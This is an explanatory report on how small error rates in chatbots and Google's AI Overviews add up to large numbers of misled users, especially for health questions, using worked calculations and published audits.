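# How many people small AI error rates mislead, and whether people check AI answers

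## What does it mean for an AI system to be wrong a small share of the time, and when is a user misled?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the AI summaries that search engines now place above their results, answer questions using language models, which are programs that learn from a very large body of text how to produce more text. Some of their answers are wrong. A reader may believe a wrong answer, or may doubt it and look elsewhere, so the share of answers that are wrong doesn't measure the share of people who end up with a false belief.

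An example about a headache shows the difference. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, describes an experiment in which researchers gave people written medical scenarios and asked them to consult a chatbot. Two participants described the same scenario in slightly different words. One typed "the worst headache I've ever had" and was told to go to the emergency room immediately. The other left that phrase out and was told to take aspirin and stay home. The condition in the scenario was life-threatening, according to Andrew Bean, an Oxford researcher and co-author of the study. The participants were playing a part, so nobody was ill. But suppose the second participant were a real patient who got the aspirin answer at home.

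### From a wrong answer to a misled user

Four separate events matter here: the answer is wrong, she sees it, she believes it, and she acts on it.

Suppose a woman asks an AI system about a pain, and the answer wrongly recommends only aspirin. She may never see the error, because it is in the eighth paragraph of a reply she stops reading after the second, or in a search summary she scrolls past. If she does see it, she is an *exposed user*, meaning a person to whom the system has shown a wrong answer, whether or not she believes it. She may not believe it, perhaps because the pain is so bad that aspirin sounds absurd. Action usually follows belief, though less reliably than one might expect. She may be convinced that aspirin is enough and still go to hospital because her sister insists on driving her, or she may have doubts and take the aspirin anyway because it is late and the hospital is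 far away.

A *misled user* is a person who accepts a wrong answer as true or acts on it. The term includes people who are not harmed. Someone who comes away with the wrong year for a battle is probably no worse off, and most people who take aspirin for a headache on bad advice will be fine.

Whether the aspirin answer was wrong depends on what it is judged against. Aspirin and rest is reasonable advice for many headaches, and the participant had left out the detail that mattered, so the answer may be defensible given what she typed, but it was wrong for her condition. Bean attributes the problem to people not knowing what they should tell the model, whereas doctors learn to ask about symptoms that a patient would not think to mention. A count of misled users has to judge the answer against her condition, because she stays home whether or not the answer was defensible. A test that gives the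 system a complete description of the case will miss this kind of error.

*Verification* means checking an AI answer against something other than that answer: a source, a professional, or one's own calculation. The patient could ring a nurse or look up the warning signs of a serious headache on a hospital's website. Rereading the answer and finding that it sounds sensible is not verification. A check can also fail to reveal an error. If the page she finds covers only ordinary tension headaches, its advice will match the chatbot's, and she will be more confident than before. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong answers revealed as wrong when somebody checks them. It is separate from how often people check, because people who check diligently but poorly can end up about as misled as people who never check. A check can also reveal an error too late to help, as a call to the doctor the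 next morning might.

OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), which announced a feature that connects medical records to the chatbot, states that ChatGPT can still make mistakes and encourages people to verify important information and discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider. But the provider is often unavailable when people use ChatGPT. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that seven in ten healthcare conversations in ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours, defined as 8am to 5pm. The share is high partly because 15 of the day's 24 hours fall outside that window. Still, most of these users could not have phoned their doctor's office when they read the answer.

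Researchers who study how people work with machines call accepting wrong AI output *overreliance* and rejecting correct output *underreliance*. The patient overrelies if she takes the aspirin and goes to bed. The participant who got the correct advice would have underrelied by dismissing it as overcautious and staying home, which in this scenario is just as dangerous. A warning label that makes people distrust every answer equally will reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

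*Automation bias*, a related idea that predates chatbots, is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of searching for information oneself. It covers cases where the aid omits something as well as cases where it is wrong. If a chatbot never asks how suddenly the headache came on, a user with automation bias assumes the question is unimportant.

Without a chatbot, the patient might have asked a relative, who might also have said aspirin. The *net number misled* is the number of people the AI misleads minus the number who would have been misled by the source they would otherwise have used. Robert Wachter, a doctor at UC San Francisco whom Riddle interviewed, makes a similar comparison in defending medical chatbots. He argues that care is expensive and hard to get, and that the tools' advice is a good deal better than no advice, or a second cousin's. He may well be right on average. But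 even when the net figure is negative, because the AI misleads fewer people than the alternative would have, the gross figure can still be very large.

### What an error rate counts

An *error rate* is the share of a system's answers that are wrong, and it depends heavily on what one counts. Suppose that 1% of a hypothetical system's factual claims are wrong, each answer contains ten claims, each conversation contains five answers, and a user has ten conversations a month. If the errors are independent, the chance that *n* claims include at least one error is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

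| Unit | Claims in it | Share with at least one wrong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 1 | 1% |
| Answer | 10 | 9.6% |
| Conversation | 50 | 39.5% |
| User, over a month | 500 | 99.3% |

So the system's maker could advertise an error rate of 1%, a critic could reply that two conversations in five contain an error, and a third person could add that nearly every user meets one within the month, and all three would be right.

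Errors cluster, because a model with a poor grasp of a subject tends to make several mistakes in the same answer. If each answer contains ten claims and 1% of all claims are false, the share of answers with an error can be anywhere from 1%, when every claim in the affected answers is false, to 10%, when no answer contains more than one error. An error rate per claim therefore can't be converted into a rate per answer without knowing how the errors cluster.

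An error rate also depends on whether testers count wrong claims or wrong answers. A rate per claim counts a wrong birth year in an otherwise sound account of a scientist's work the same as a wrong dose in an otherwise sound account of a medicine. To calculate a rate per answer, testers have to decide whether each answer as a whole was wrong, which is closer to what a user cares about but harder to do consistently. Either rate means little unless the testers state what they counted as an error.

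The choice of questions matters at least as much. Riddle also reported a study in which researchers put medical scenarios directly to AI systems. In 52% of the emergency cases, the systems treated the problem as less serious than it was. Yet Girish Nadkarni, a doctor and AI researcher at Mount Sinai who co-wrote the study, said that ChatGPT got the textbook emergencies right and had trouble with more complicated cases, where the answer depended on how long a patient could safely wait. Adding more textbook cases to the test would therefore lower the 52% without any change in the systems. An OpenAI spokesperson raised a similar objection, saying that the study did not represent the way people actually use ChatGPT. That is a fair point about the overall rate, but it is a weaker defense of the errors in complicated cases, because real patients do sometimes have such cases.

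Some published percentages look like error rates but measure something else. In the experiment with the headache, participants who had consulted a chatbot identified the condition only about a third of the time, and 43% made the correct decision about what to do next. Some of the other 57% may have received good advice and ignored it, and others may never have typed in the symptom that mattered. The 57% reflects how the person and the chatbot did together, so it is neither the share of answers that were wrong nor the share of users whom a wrong answer misled. OpenAI objected to the experiment for a different reason, saying that it used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company has since corrected some of the problems.

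### Why wrong answers read as well as right ones

A language model writes an answer one piece of text at a time, estimating at each step which piece is likely to come next given the text so far. Training adjusts the model until its estimates fit an enormous quantity of human writing, and further training pushes it towards answers that people or automatic graders rate highly. Grammar, tone and the general form of medical advice recur constantly in that material, so the model learns them very well. A particular fact, such as how two uncommon drugs interact, may appear only a few times or never. When an answer calls for such a fact, the model still has to produce something, and it usually produces something plausible, such as a number of about the right size or a name of the right kind. If that detail is false, researchers often call it a hallucination.

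The same procedure generates the true sentences and the false ones, which is why polish tells the reader so little. With people it tells somewhat more, since a person who doesn't know much about a drug will often hesitate or sound vague, and readers bring that expectation to the screen. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. This supplies some of the missing facts, but the page may be wrong or the model may misread it, and the answer reads just as smoothly in either case. Nor does every wrong answer contain an invented fact. The aspirin answer needed only a missing symptom. (How far a model's stated confidence helps is a separate matter, because even an accurate 90% leaves one answer in ten wrong.)

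### How many people use these systems

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on September 29, refers to "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which might include users of other products besides ChatGPT. However, Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026), a live report from the same event, reports that chief executive Sam Altman said 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), which relays Business Insider's account of a press briefing on December 2, gives the figure as more than 1.2 billion.

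ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, so the audience grew by about a third in seven months. It is unclear what period the one billion in that headline covers, because OpenAI's statement said only "active users". Mediasat notes that in June the company was still counting by the month. A monthly count includes everyone who visits at least once in the month, so it is normally higher than a weekly one.

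OpenAI said in a January report that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT healthcare questions, and that one in four of its more than 800 million regular users, or upwards of 200 million people, asks one each week. These figures suggest that the typical person in this group asks on one or two days a week. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) reported that the company also gave a weekly figure of more than 230 million that month. That figure was for "health- and wellness-related" questions, a broader category, which may explain the gap. By July 23, OpenAI put the number of people asking health-related questions at more than 300 million a week. The daily figure of 40 million dates from when ChatGPT was much smaller and is probably too low by now.

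These figures count people who ask questions, and much of what they ask about is far less serious than a life-threatening headache. For example, between 1.6 and 1.9 million messages a week concern health insurance, such as comparing plans or disputing bills.

Search engines reach people who never open a chatbot. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or nearly 14 billion a day. The yearly figure comes from Google's internal data, and Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year* (2025) took it from a Google blog post. In March 2026 the Daily Tribune (2026) still put the total at about five trillion and growing. People read fewer AI summaries than that, because many searches don't produce one and many users skip it when there is one. AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search, gives a better idea of deliberate use. It had passed one billion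 monthly users by May 19, 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google AI Mode hits 1 billion users* (2026).

All of the ChatGPT and Google totals above start from the companies' own data, but there is an independent check for the United States. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults conducted between February 17 and 23, 2026, found that 49% use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. Pew changed the question in between, so the size of the rise is approximate. The survey also found that 24% of adults use chatbots daily, including 4% who do so almost constantly, and those heavy users will meet far more wrong answers than the average suggests. One adult in five uses chatbots to get medical advice.

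In Pew's full report on the survey, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) write that non-users, the other half of the population, most often gave lack of interest as their reason for not using chatbots, followed by worries about privacy and accuracy. To some extent, then, the people most inclined to distrust a chatbot's answer have excluded themselves from the exposed group, and those who remain may be more trusting than the public at large.

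More people read AI search summaries than use chatbots. Pew Research Center found that 60% of US adults read the summaries, 30% do not, and 10% were not sure whether they ever had.

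## How does a small error rate become a large number of misled people?

The size of the audience is only the first number in the calculation. The others are how many questions each person asks, the error rate, the share of wrong answers that nobody catches, and the share of those that people accept or act on. Multiplied together, they give the number of misled users:

misled users = users × questions each × error rate × share not caught × share accepted or acted on

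Health questions are a convenient example. OpenAI said that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, and that health messages total billions a week. Even two billion a week would be about seven messages per person per day. Some of those will be follow-ups or thank-yous, so this example uses a low estimate of one question per person, or 40 million a day.

Now assume that the system gets 1% of them wrong, which is a round number and not a measurement. That gives 400,000 wrong answers a day. Suppose users take 58% of those answers to a doctor, and doctors catch every error they see. The 58% is borrowed from a poll by KFF (2026), an American health policy organization, in which that share of adults who had used AI for physical health advice said they later followed up with a provider. That leaves 168,000 uncaught errors. If users accept 80% of them, which is another assumption,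 the system misleads about 134,000 people a day.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Misled users per day |
|---|---|
| None | 134,000 |
| Three questions per person instead of one | 403,000 |
| Error rate of 0.1% | 13,000 |
| Error rate of 5% | 672,000 |
| Users never take 16% of wrong answers to a doctor | 51,000 |
| Doctors catch only 70% of the errors they see | 190,000 |
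| Users accept 40% of uncaught errors | 67,000 |

The 16% comes from a West Health survey, which found that 84% of recent AI health users still saw a healthcare provider. Two surveys on roughly the same subject therefore give totals that differ by a factor of more than 2.5. The acceptance rate is just as uncertain, and an answer's wording alone might change it substantially. Ortiz, in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, describes an experiment in which nearly 90% of participants trusted answers that opened with certainty, while about 90% chose to look the answer up themselves when it opened with a hedge.

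Doubling any factor doubles the total, but some of the assumed values could be further off than others. The acceptance rate can't exceed 100%, so that assumption could be too low by a quarter at most. The error rate could easily be ten times too high or several times too low. Combining all the favorable rows gives a total of about 2,600 people misled a day, and combining all the unfavorable ones gives about 2.9 million.

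### Why the published figures don't simply multiply

Shares can be multiplied only if each one describes the cases left over from the step before. The calculation needs the share of *wrong* answers that users never took to a doctor, and then the acceptance rate among those answers. KFF's figure instead counts people over a year, so someone who asked fifty questions and saw a doctor about one of them could count as having followed up. It also covers only American adults, whereas the 40 million are spread around the world.

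The mismatch can matter even when every average is correct. Suppose that 36 million of the day's questions are routine, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 4 million are complicated, with an error rate of 5.5%. That still makes 400,000 wrong answers. Suppose also that users take 55% of the routine answers and 85% of the complicated ones to a doctor, which averages 58%. Then 114,000 wrong answers go unchecked by a doctor instead of 168,000, because people check most where the system errs most. If users accept 80% of those, the system misleads about 91,000 people instead of 134,000.

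The total could also be higher if the people with the most complicated problems are the ones who can't afford a doctor. People who distrust an answer are probably the most likely to have it checked, so those who don't check may well accept more than 80% of what they read. To settle these questions, a study would have to follow the same people from the wrong answer to the decision; better averages for each factor wouldn't be enough.

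### One user over a year

If one person asks *n* questions and errors are independent, the chance of getting at least one wrong answer is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ, where *e* is the error rate. This is the same formula as for claims in a conversation.

Ten questions a week, or 520 a year, is a fairly ordinary rate. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 each. The paper classifies 49% of messages as "Asking", meaning the user wanted information or advice, which is about 13 a week per user.

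A user who asks ten questions a week asks 520 a year. At an error rate of 1%, that user should expect about five wrong answers a year and has about a 99.5% chance of getting at least one. At 0.1%, the chance is still 41%. The user has a 50% chance of having received a wrong answer after about seven weeks at 1%, and after about sixteen months at 0.1%. If the user still believes one in three wrong answers after any doubts and checks, the chance of being misled at least once in the year is 82% at an error rate of 1% and 16% at 0.1%.

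These figures are too high if some people ask much harder questions than others, because the errors are then concentrated among fewer people. Suppose half the users ask about subjects where the error rate is 0.1% and half about subjects where it is 1.9%. The average is still 1%, but 41% of the first half and almost all of the second half will encounter an error within the year. The overall share is therefore about 70%, not 99.5%.

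For the same reason, a count of wrong answers overstates the number of people misled. At 134,000 a day, the health illustration gives about 49 million cases of a misled user in a year. If those cases were spread at random over 300 million people, roughly the number of weekly health users OpenAI reported in July, they would mislead about 45 million people. If half of them involved 10 million heavy users, such as people managing a chronic illness, the number would be about 33 million. Repetition within a conversation widens the gap, since a user who gets a wrong dose and asks three follow-up questions may receive four wrong answers but is still one person. User counts also overstate the number of people, though by less, because one person with two accounts counts twice, as Chatterji and colleagues note.

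### When everyone gets the same wrong answer

The errors discussed so far affect users separately. Errors can also be *correlated*, as when people who ask the same system the same question all get the same wrong answer.

Suppose a million people ask a system 100 different questions, with 10,000 people asking each one, and the error rate is 1%. On average, 10,000 people get a wrong answer, whether or not the errors are correlated. Correlation affects how far the actual number is likely to stray from that average. If each person's answer is right or wrong independently, the standard deviation, the usual measure of this spread, is about 100, so the number of people who get a wrong answer will nearly always fall between 9,700 and 10,300.

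If everyone who asks a given question gets the same answer, the number of people who get a wrong answer has a standard deviation of about 10,000. There is a 37% chance that all 100 answers are right. There is a 26% chance that at least two are wrong, which gives a wrong answer to 20,000 people or more, and about one chance in 300 that at least five are wrong, which gives a wrong answer to 50,000 or more.

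Real systems fall somewhere in between, because answers vary with the wording of the question and with chance. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* notes that identical searches can produce different answers seconds apart. But a little correlation goes a long way. For *N* people in groups of *m*, with a correlation *ρ* between the errors of any two people in the same group, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is *N* × *e* × (1 − *e*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]. With groups of 10,000 this gives:

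| Correlation between users asking the same question | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 3,150 |
| 1 | 9,950 |

If a million patients consult 10,000 doctors, 100 patients to each, and doctors are wrong in 1% of cases, about 10,000 patients again get a wrong answer. Even if each doctor were wrong with either all 100 patients or none, the standard deviation of that total would be only about 1,000, because one doctor's false belief affects only that doctor's patients. Doctors aren't fully independent, though, since those who follow the same guideline will be wrong together if the guideline is wrong.

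Correlated errors also weaken the informal checks people use. A patient who asks her sister about an answer gets no second opinion if the sister has already asked the same chatbot. Asking a rival chatbot helps only if it makes different errors, and there is now a fair amount of evidence that rivals often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

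Some of this agreement would arise among independent test-takers too, since certain wrong options are simply more tempting. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to remove that effect. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other models' wrong answers to estimate how often the pair would coincide by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the pairs whose text had the most similar patterns averaged 0.167, and the least similar pairs averaged 0.086. The shared errors survive the correction, but they look a good deal less dramatic than 60% against 33%. (The two scales are not directly comparable, partly because Tieman and Markou also counted cases where only one model of the pair was wrong.)

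The overlap seems to be larger for numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough estimates of quantities. The errors of two answers correlated at about 0.91 when they came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different ones. At a correlation of 0.59, averaging 30 different models reduces error only as much as averaging 1.65 independent ones would. According to the paper, mistakes in the answer key would also produce this pattern.

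Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. That comparison probably makes the models look worse than they are. Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who know nothing and say 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors. Spiro also tested whether the models' biases had spread to people on Metaculus, a forecasting website, after ChatGPT's launch, and detected no effect. But the test could easily have missed a small effect, and experienced forecasters are unlikely to copy a chatbot.

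A second model catches some errors. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined nonexistent code components that models recommend to programmers using the language Rust. In that study, 55% of the false module names came from more than one model, compared with only 25% of the other false names.

Researchers who study hiring and lending call reliance on one shared algorithm *algorithmic monoculture*. Kleinberg and Raghavan argued in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that it carries risks even when no unexpected shock occurs. One worry is that the same people will lose out everywhere. Bommasani (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, found that systems that shared training data failed the same individuals more consistently, but the results for systems built on a shared model were mixed. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether monoculture makes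 applicants more likely to be rejected everywhere. The argument applies only loosely to chatbot users, who aren't applying for anything, but someone with a rare illness might well get a bad answer from every system she tries.

One large advantage of a shared system is that its maker can correct an error for everybody at once, while correcting 10,000 doctors takes 10,000 conversations or a guideline that all of them read. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported in June that the share of health responses with at least one flagged factuality issue had fallen by 71% in two months. If actual errors fell by as much, the 134,000 misled users in the illustration would become 39,000. OpenAI gave no absolute rate, and its automatic monitors flag *possible* issues, so the real improvement may be larger or smaller. A correction also doesn't reach people who have already read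 the old answer and closed the window.

### Compared with what?

David Bader, a computer scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Ortiz that the scale of AI search summaries should worry people more than their accuracy rate. He was responding to an estimate that Google's summaries are wrong about one time in ten, which at Google's volume means millions of wrong answers an hour. The Decoder objects that the study behind the estimate did not test whether ordinary search results would have given users better answers. Websites contain errors too, and any source that a billion people consult will mislead many of them.

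We can account for this objection by subtracting the people whom the alternative would have misled, which gives the net number misled. Suppose that without the chatbot, the people asking the 40 million health questions would have asked web forums and relatives instead, that 3% of those answers would have been wrong, and that people would have caught and accepted errors at the same rates as with the chatbot. The alternative would then have misled about 403,000 people a day. The chatbot misleads 134,000, so the net number is about −269,000.

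Some people can be worse off even when the net number is negative. If 30,000 people would have been misled with or without the chatbot, it has spared 373,000 people a false belief and given one to 104,000 others who would otherwise have avoided it. Those 104,000 are a reason to reduce the error rate, however bad the forums are. The gross number therefore still matters to a developer deciding what to fix, while someone deciding whether to recommend the chatbot needs the net number.

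Whether the net number is positive or negative depends heavily on how people treat the alternative. In the illustration, about a third of the chatbot's wrong answers mislead the user. If people are more suspicious of forums, and only one wrong forum answer in ten misleads anyone, the forums mislead 120,000 people and the chatbot misleads slightly more, even though its error rate is a third of theirs. People also ask the chatbot some questions that they would never have asked anyone else. If these make up a quarter of the 40 million, there are no people misled by another source to subtract for them, and the net number in the original example shrinks from −269,000 to −168,000.

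But a person who asks nobody can still have a false belief. OpenAI describes a woman in San Francisco whose mother, in Indonesia, suddenly lost some of her vision. The family attributed it to fatigue. ChatGPT warned of a possible blood pressure crisis and stroke, a blood pressure reading supported the warning, and the mother went to hospital. OpenAI chose the story, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT corrects a false belief, but a net count of misled people would be too high if it left out cases like this one.

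There is little evidence comparing AI answers with the alternatives. OpenAI asked physicians to write answers to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians rated the model's answers higher and found fewer failures in them, such as missed warning signs. However, OpenAI was testing its own product, and the test compared only written answers, whereas a doctor in a clinic can examine the patient. It also didn't measure how many readers each set of answers would have misled. On the forecasting questions, by contrast, Spiro found that the Metaculus community's predictions had about half the squared error of the best of the three models, so people who consulted one of those models instead of the community forecast were, on average, worse informed.

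## How often are AI answers wrong in practice, and can the published totals be trusted?

The 1% error rate in the health illustration was an assumption. The most widely quoted measured rate is for Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results. Oumi, an AI start-up, tested them at the request of the New York Times, whose article also appeared in The Star as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* The article reports that Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026. The overviews were right 85% of the time in October, when Google's Gemini 2 model handled the most complex questions, and 91% of the time in February, after Google had moved to Gemini 3.

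### From one in ten to 57 million an hour

The newspaper derived tens of millions of wrong answers an hour from this. Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour. If every search produced an overview and one overview in ten were wrong, Google would give 57 million wrong answers an hour, the figure in TechSpot. That is 500 billion a year. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) estimates 225 billion a year from the same test, because it uses 9% instead of 10% and assumes that only half of searches produce an overview.

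Chandler gives no source for the figure of one half, and measured values vary widely. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, entered 55,393 trending US queries into Google in March and April 2026, and 13.7% returned an overview. The share was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 3.4% for two-word queries. About half of the sample concerned sports, so 13.7% is unlikely to be the rate for all Google searches. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, got an overview for 96.4% of the health questions they entered.

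| Searches with an overview | Overviews that are wrong | Wrong overviews per hour | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 57 million | 500 billion |
| 50% | 9% | 26 million | 225 billion |
| 13.7% | 9% | 7 million | 62 billion |
| 13.7% | 1% | 0.8 million | 7 billion |

The 1% in the last row is also an assumption, but even that row gives about 19 million wrong overviews a day. So "millions a day" is fairly safe, while "tens of millions an hour" holds only if overviews appear on a large share of searches and the error rate is near Oumi's.

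### What the 9% measures

Oumi took its searches from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that OpenAI compiled to test what models know. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the set, describes it as a challenge for the leading models of the time, and both GPT-4o and Claude scored below 50%. OpenAI chose the questions to be difficult. According to Ortiz, each needed a single indisputable answer that would not change over time, and at least one of two OpenAI models had to get it wrong. Few people type such questions into Google. A typical one asks how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride in the 2017–18 season, and 119 ask when various Colombian municipalities were founded.

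The Decoder points out that choosing questions a model has already failed raises the error rate. But OpenAI designed the question set for models without internet access, and the overviews can search the web. Looking up a founding date is much easier than remembering it, so the questions were probably much easier for the overviews than for the models OpenAI used to select them. In Google's tests, Gemini 3 on its own gave incorrect information 28% of the time.

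Google objected that the questions don't reflect what people search for, that the answer key contains mistakes, and that Oumi used one AI system to grade another.

The complaint about the answer key has some substance. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Google cleaned up SimpleQA and published a smaller version. When 1,218 questions were left, they removed 101 because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed, and another 44 because the sources gave numbers too far apart. That is 12% of the questions, which would be enough to explain all of the overviews' apparent errors (9%). However, the researchers had deliberately kept questions that three leading models all got wrong, and every good model is marked wrong on a question whose key is mistaken. The share of bad questions in the full set is therefore probably lower. If it were 3%,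 and the overviews answered those questions correctly, a third of their apparent errors would disappear.

Gemini models get similar scores on the two versions of the test because two changes largely cancelled out. Correcting the questions and answers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4. Haas and colleagues then removed questions that all the leading models got right, to keep the test hard, and the score fell to 55.6. This weakens Webb's (2026) reply, in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, that the mistakes can't matter much because Gemini models score within about 3% of each other on the two versions.

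The objection to AI grading seems less serious for this part of the study, because OpenAI's GPT-5 compared each overview with the answer key, and checking the year a museum opened takes little judgment. Google's cleaned-up version also uses an AI grader.

Webb's article raises two problems that Google's objections don't cover. The 91% accuracy figure in his chart is for 1,609 overviews, not all 4,326, because Oumi analyzed only those for which it could find every linked passage. Nobody knows whether the other overviews were better or worse. Oumi also graded only the answer to the question asked. An overview that gave the right year but added a false story about the building counted as correct, so the share of overviews with any false statement may be higher than 9%.

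The remaining criticism is that the test questions don't match real searches, which Maarten Sap, who studies language technology at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz was "somewhat valid". This mismatch could change the total more than anything else. Suppose one overview in twenty answers a question as awkward as SimpleQA's, with an error rate of 9%, and the rest are wrong 0.5% of the time. The average error rate is then about 0.9%, roughly that in the last row of the table. But the real average could also be higher than 9%, because many of the questions people ask have no short, indisputable answer and are harder to get completely right. The figure is also becoming dated, since Google launched Gemini 3.5 in May.

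### Do the links support the answers?

The New York Times also reported that 56% of the correct answers in February were "ungrounded", up from 37% in October, meaning the linked pages didn't fully support them. In one wrong answer that was also poorly supported, Google said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987 instead of 1986. Of the three pages it linked to, one didn't mention the date, one was vague, and the third, from Wikipedia, gave both years.

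Webb's charts suggest that the newspaper described the two percentages slightly wrongly. The percentages match a comparison of 158 searches for which Oumi had usable overviews from both models, but there they are shares of all overviews, not just the correct ones. As shares of the correct ones, they would be about 42% and 60%. On the larger February set the share is 57%, so the newspaper's 56% is close enough. The increase was measured on only 158 searches, but a 19-point jump is unlikely to be due to chance even in a sample that small.

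Oumi used a strict standard that failed a whole overview for one unsupported detail. Of the individual claims, 67% had support. Xu and colleagues also counted claims and found support for 89%. They checked each claim against the full text of the linked pages, whereas Oumi checked only the passages the links pointed to, so it would have missed support elsewhere on the page. Most of the 11% that Xu and colleagues found unsupported were claims that no linked page mentioned. Only 2.7% of all claims contradicted a linked page. For example, one overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but its source explained that the spacecraft would only loop around it.

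Xu and colleagues regard their 11% as an upper limit. They couldn't read linked posts on social media, and if those posts supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the figure would drop to about 5%. Their software also wrongly flagged claims about the weather, because the forecast had often changed by the time it read the page.

The two academic studies got very different results for health. Xu and colleagues found support for 95% of health claims, while Agnoli and colleagues found support for only about 57% of the health statements they could check (margin of error 45% to 69%). Part of the gap comes from the software. Agnoli and colleagues used a public version of Oumi's checker, which was stricter than the people who rechecked a sample of its verdicts, though the 57% already corrects for this. The questions also differed. Xu and colleagues had only 74 health overviews,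 all from trending searches, while Agnoli and colleagues used thousands of longer, more complicated questions.

None of these percentages can be used as an error rate, because a statement can be true even if the linked pages don't support it. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well an overview's links supported it and how well it met doctors' criteria, and overviews without links did about as well as the others. They suggest this may be because the model writes mostly from what it learned in training and finds pages to cite afterwards.

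They matter more for the detection rate. A user who follows a link can catch an error only if the page contains the right information. Some pages do. For example, Google told Oumi that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but linked to a page that listed him. A user who followed the Marley links, however, would have been left unsure.

### How much the questions change the rate

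Agnoli and colleagues provide the most recent large test on health. On September 16–18, 2026, they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI collection of realistic health conversations for which doctors wrote grading criteria. An older OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, then graded the overviews. (It agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another.)

Some of the questions had a general criterion that the answer contain no factually incorrect information, and 6.6% of the overviews failed it. For 2,065 questions, the doctors had also named particular inaccurate or harmful claims that an answer should avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. On these questions, 22.2% of the overviews made at least one of the named claims, as did 28% of those that had passed the general check. Presumably a grader finds an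 error more easily when someone has described it in advance.

Doctors name such claims for questions where they expect problems, so 22.2% is too high for the whole set. If none of the other overviews made a harmful claim, the share across all 3,474 usable overviews would be about 13%. The error rate for the same answers is therefore 7%, 13% or 22%, depending on the criterion and on which questions are in the denominator. Most of the accuracy points the overviews lost were for omissions, which can mislead a patient even if every sentence is true.

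An audit in the journal BMJ Open found a much higher figure. The researchers asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 medical questions each. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, 49.6% of the 250 answers were problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic. News coverage in April 2026 reported this as chatbots getting half of medical questions wrong, but "problematic" is a broader category than "wrong". BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* defines a problematic answer as one that could plausibly lead a lay person to ineffective treatment or to harm if followed without professional guidance.

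The researchers chose subjects where misinformation is common, such as stem cells and athletic performance, and worded the questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice. They acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. The wording clearly affected the results, since open-ended questions produced 40 of the highly problematic answers and questions with a fixed set of possible answers produced only about nine. The researchers ran the test in February 2025, and the companies have since replaced those models. The audit is good evidence that chatbots of that time gave bad advice when asked leading questions, but we can learn rather little from it about how often a current chatbot misinforms someone who asks a neutral question.

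| Test | When | What counted as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | Claim contradicts a linked page | 2.7% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues | September 2026 | Any factually incorrect information | 6.6% of overviews |
| Oumi | February 2026 | Wrong answer to a SimpleQA question | 9% of overviews |
| Agnoli and colleagues | September 2026 | Harmful or inaccurate claim that doctors had named | 22.2% of overviews |
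| BMJ Open audit | February 2025 | Could lead to harm or ineffective treatment | 49.6% of answers |

Four of these five rows describe the same Google product within eight months. It would be a mistake to average them or to read the differences as progress or decline.

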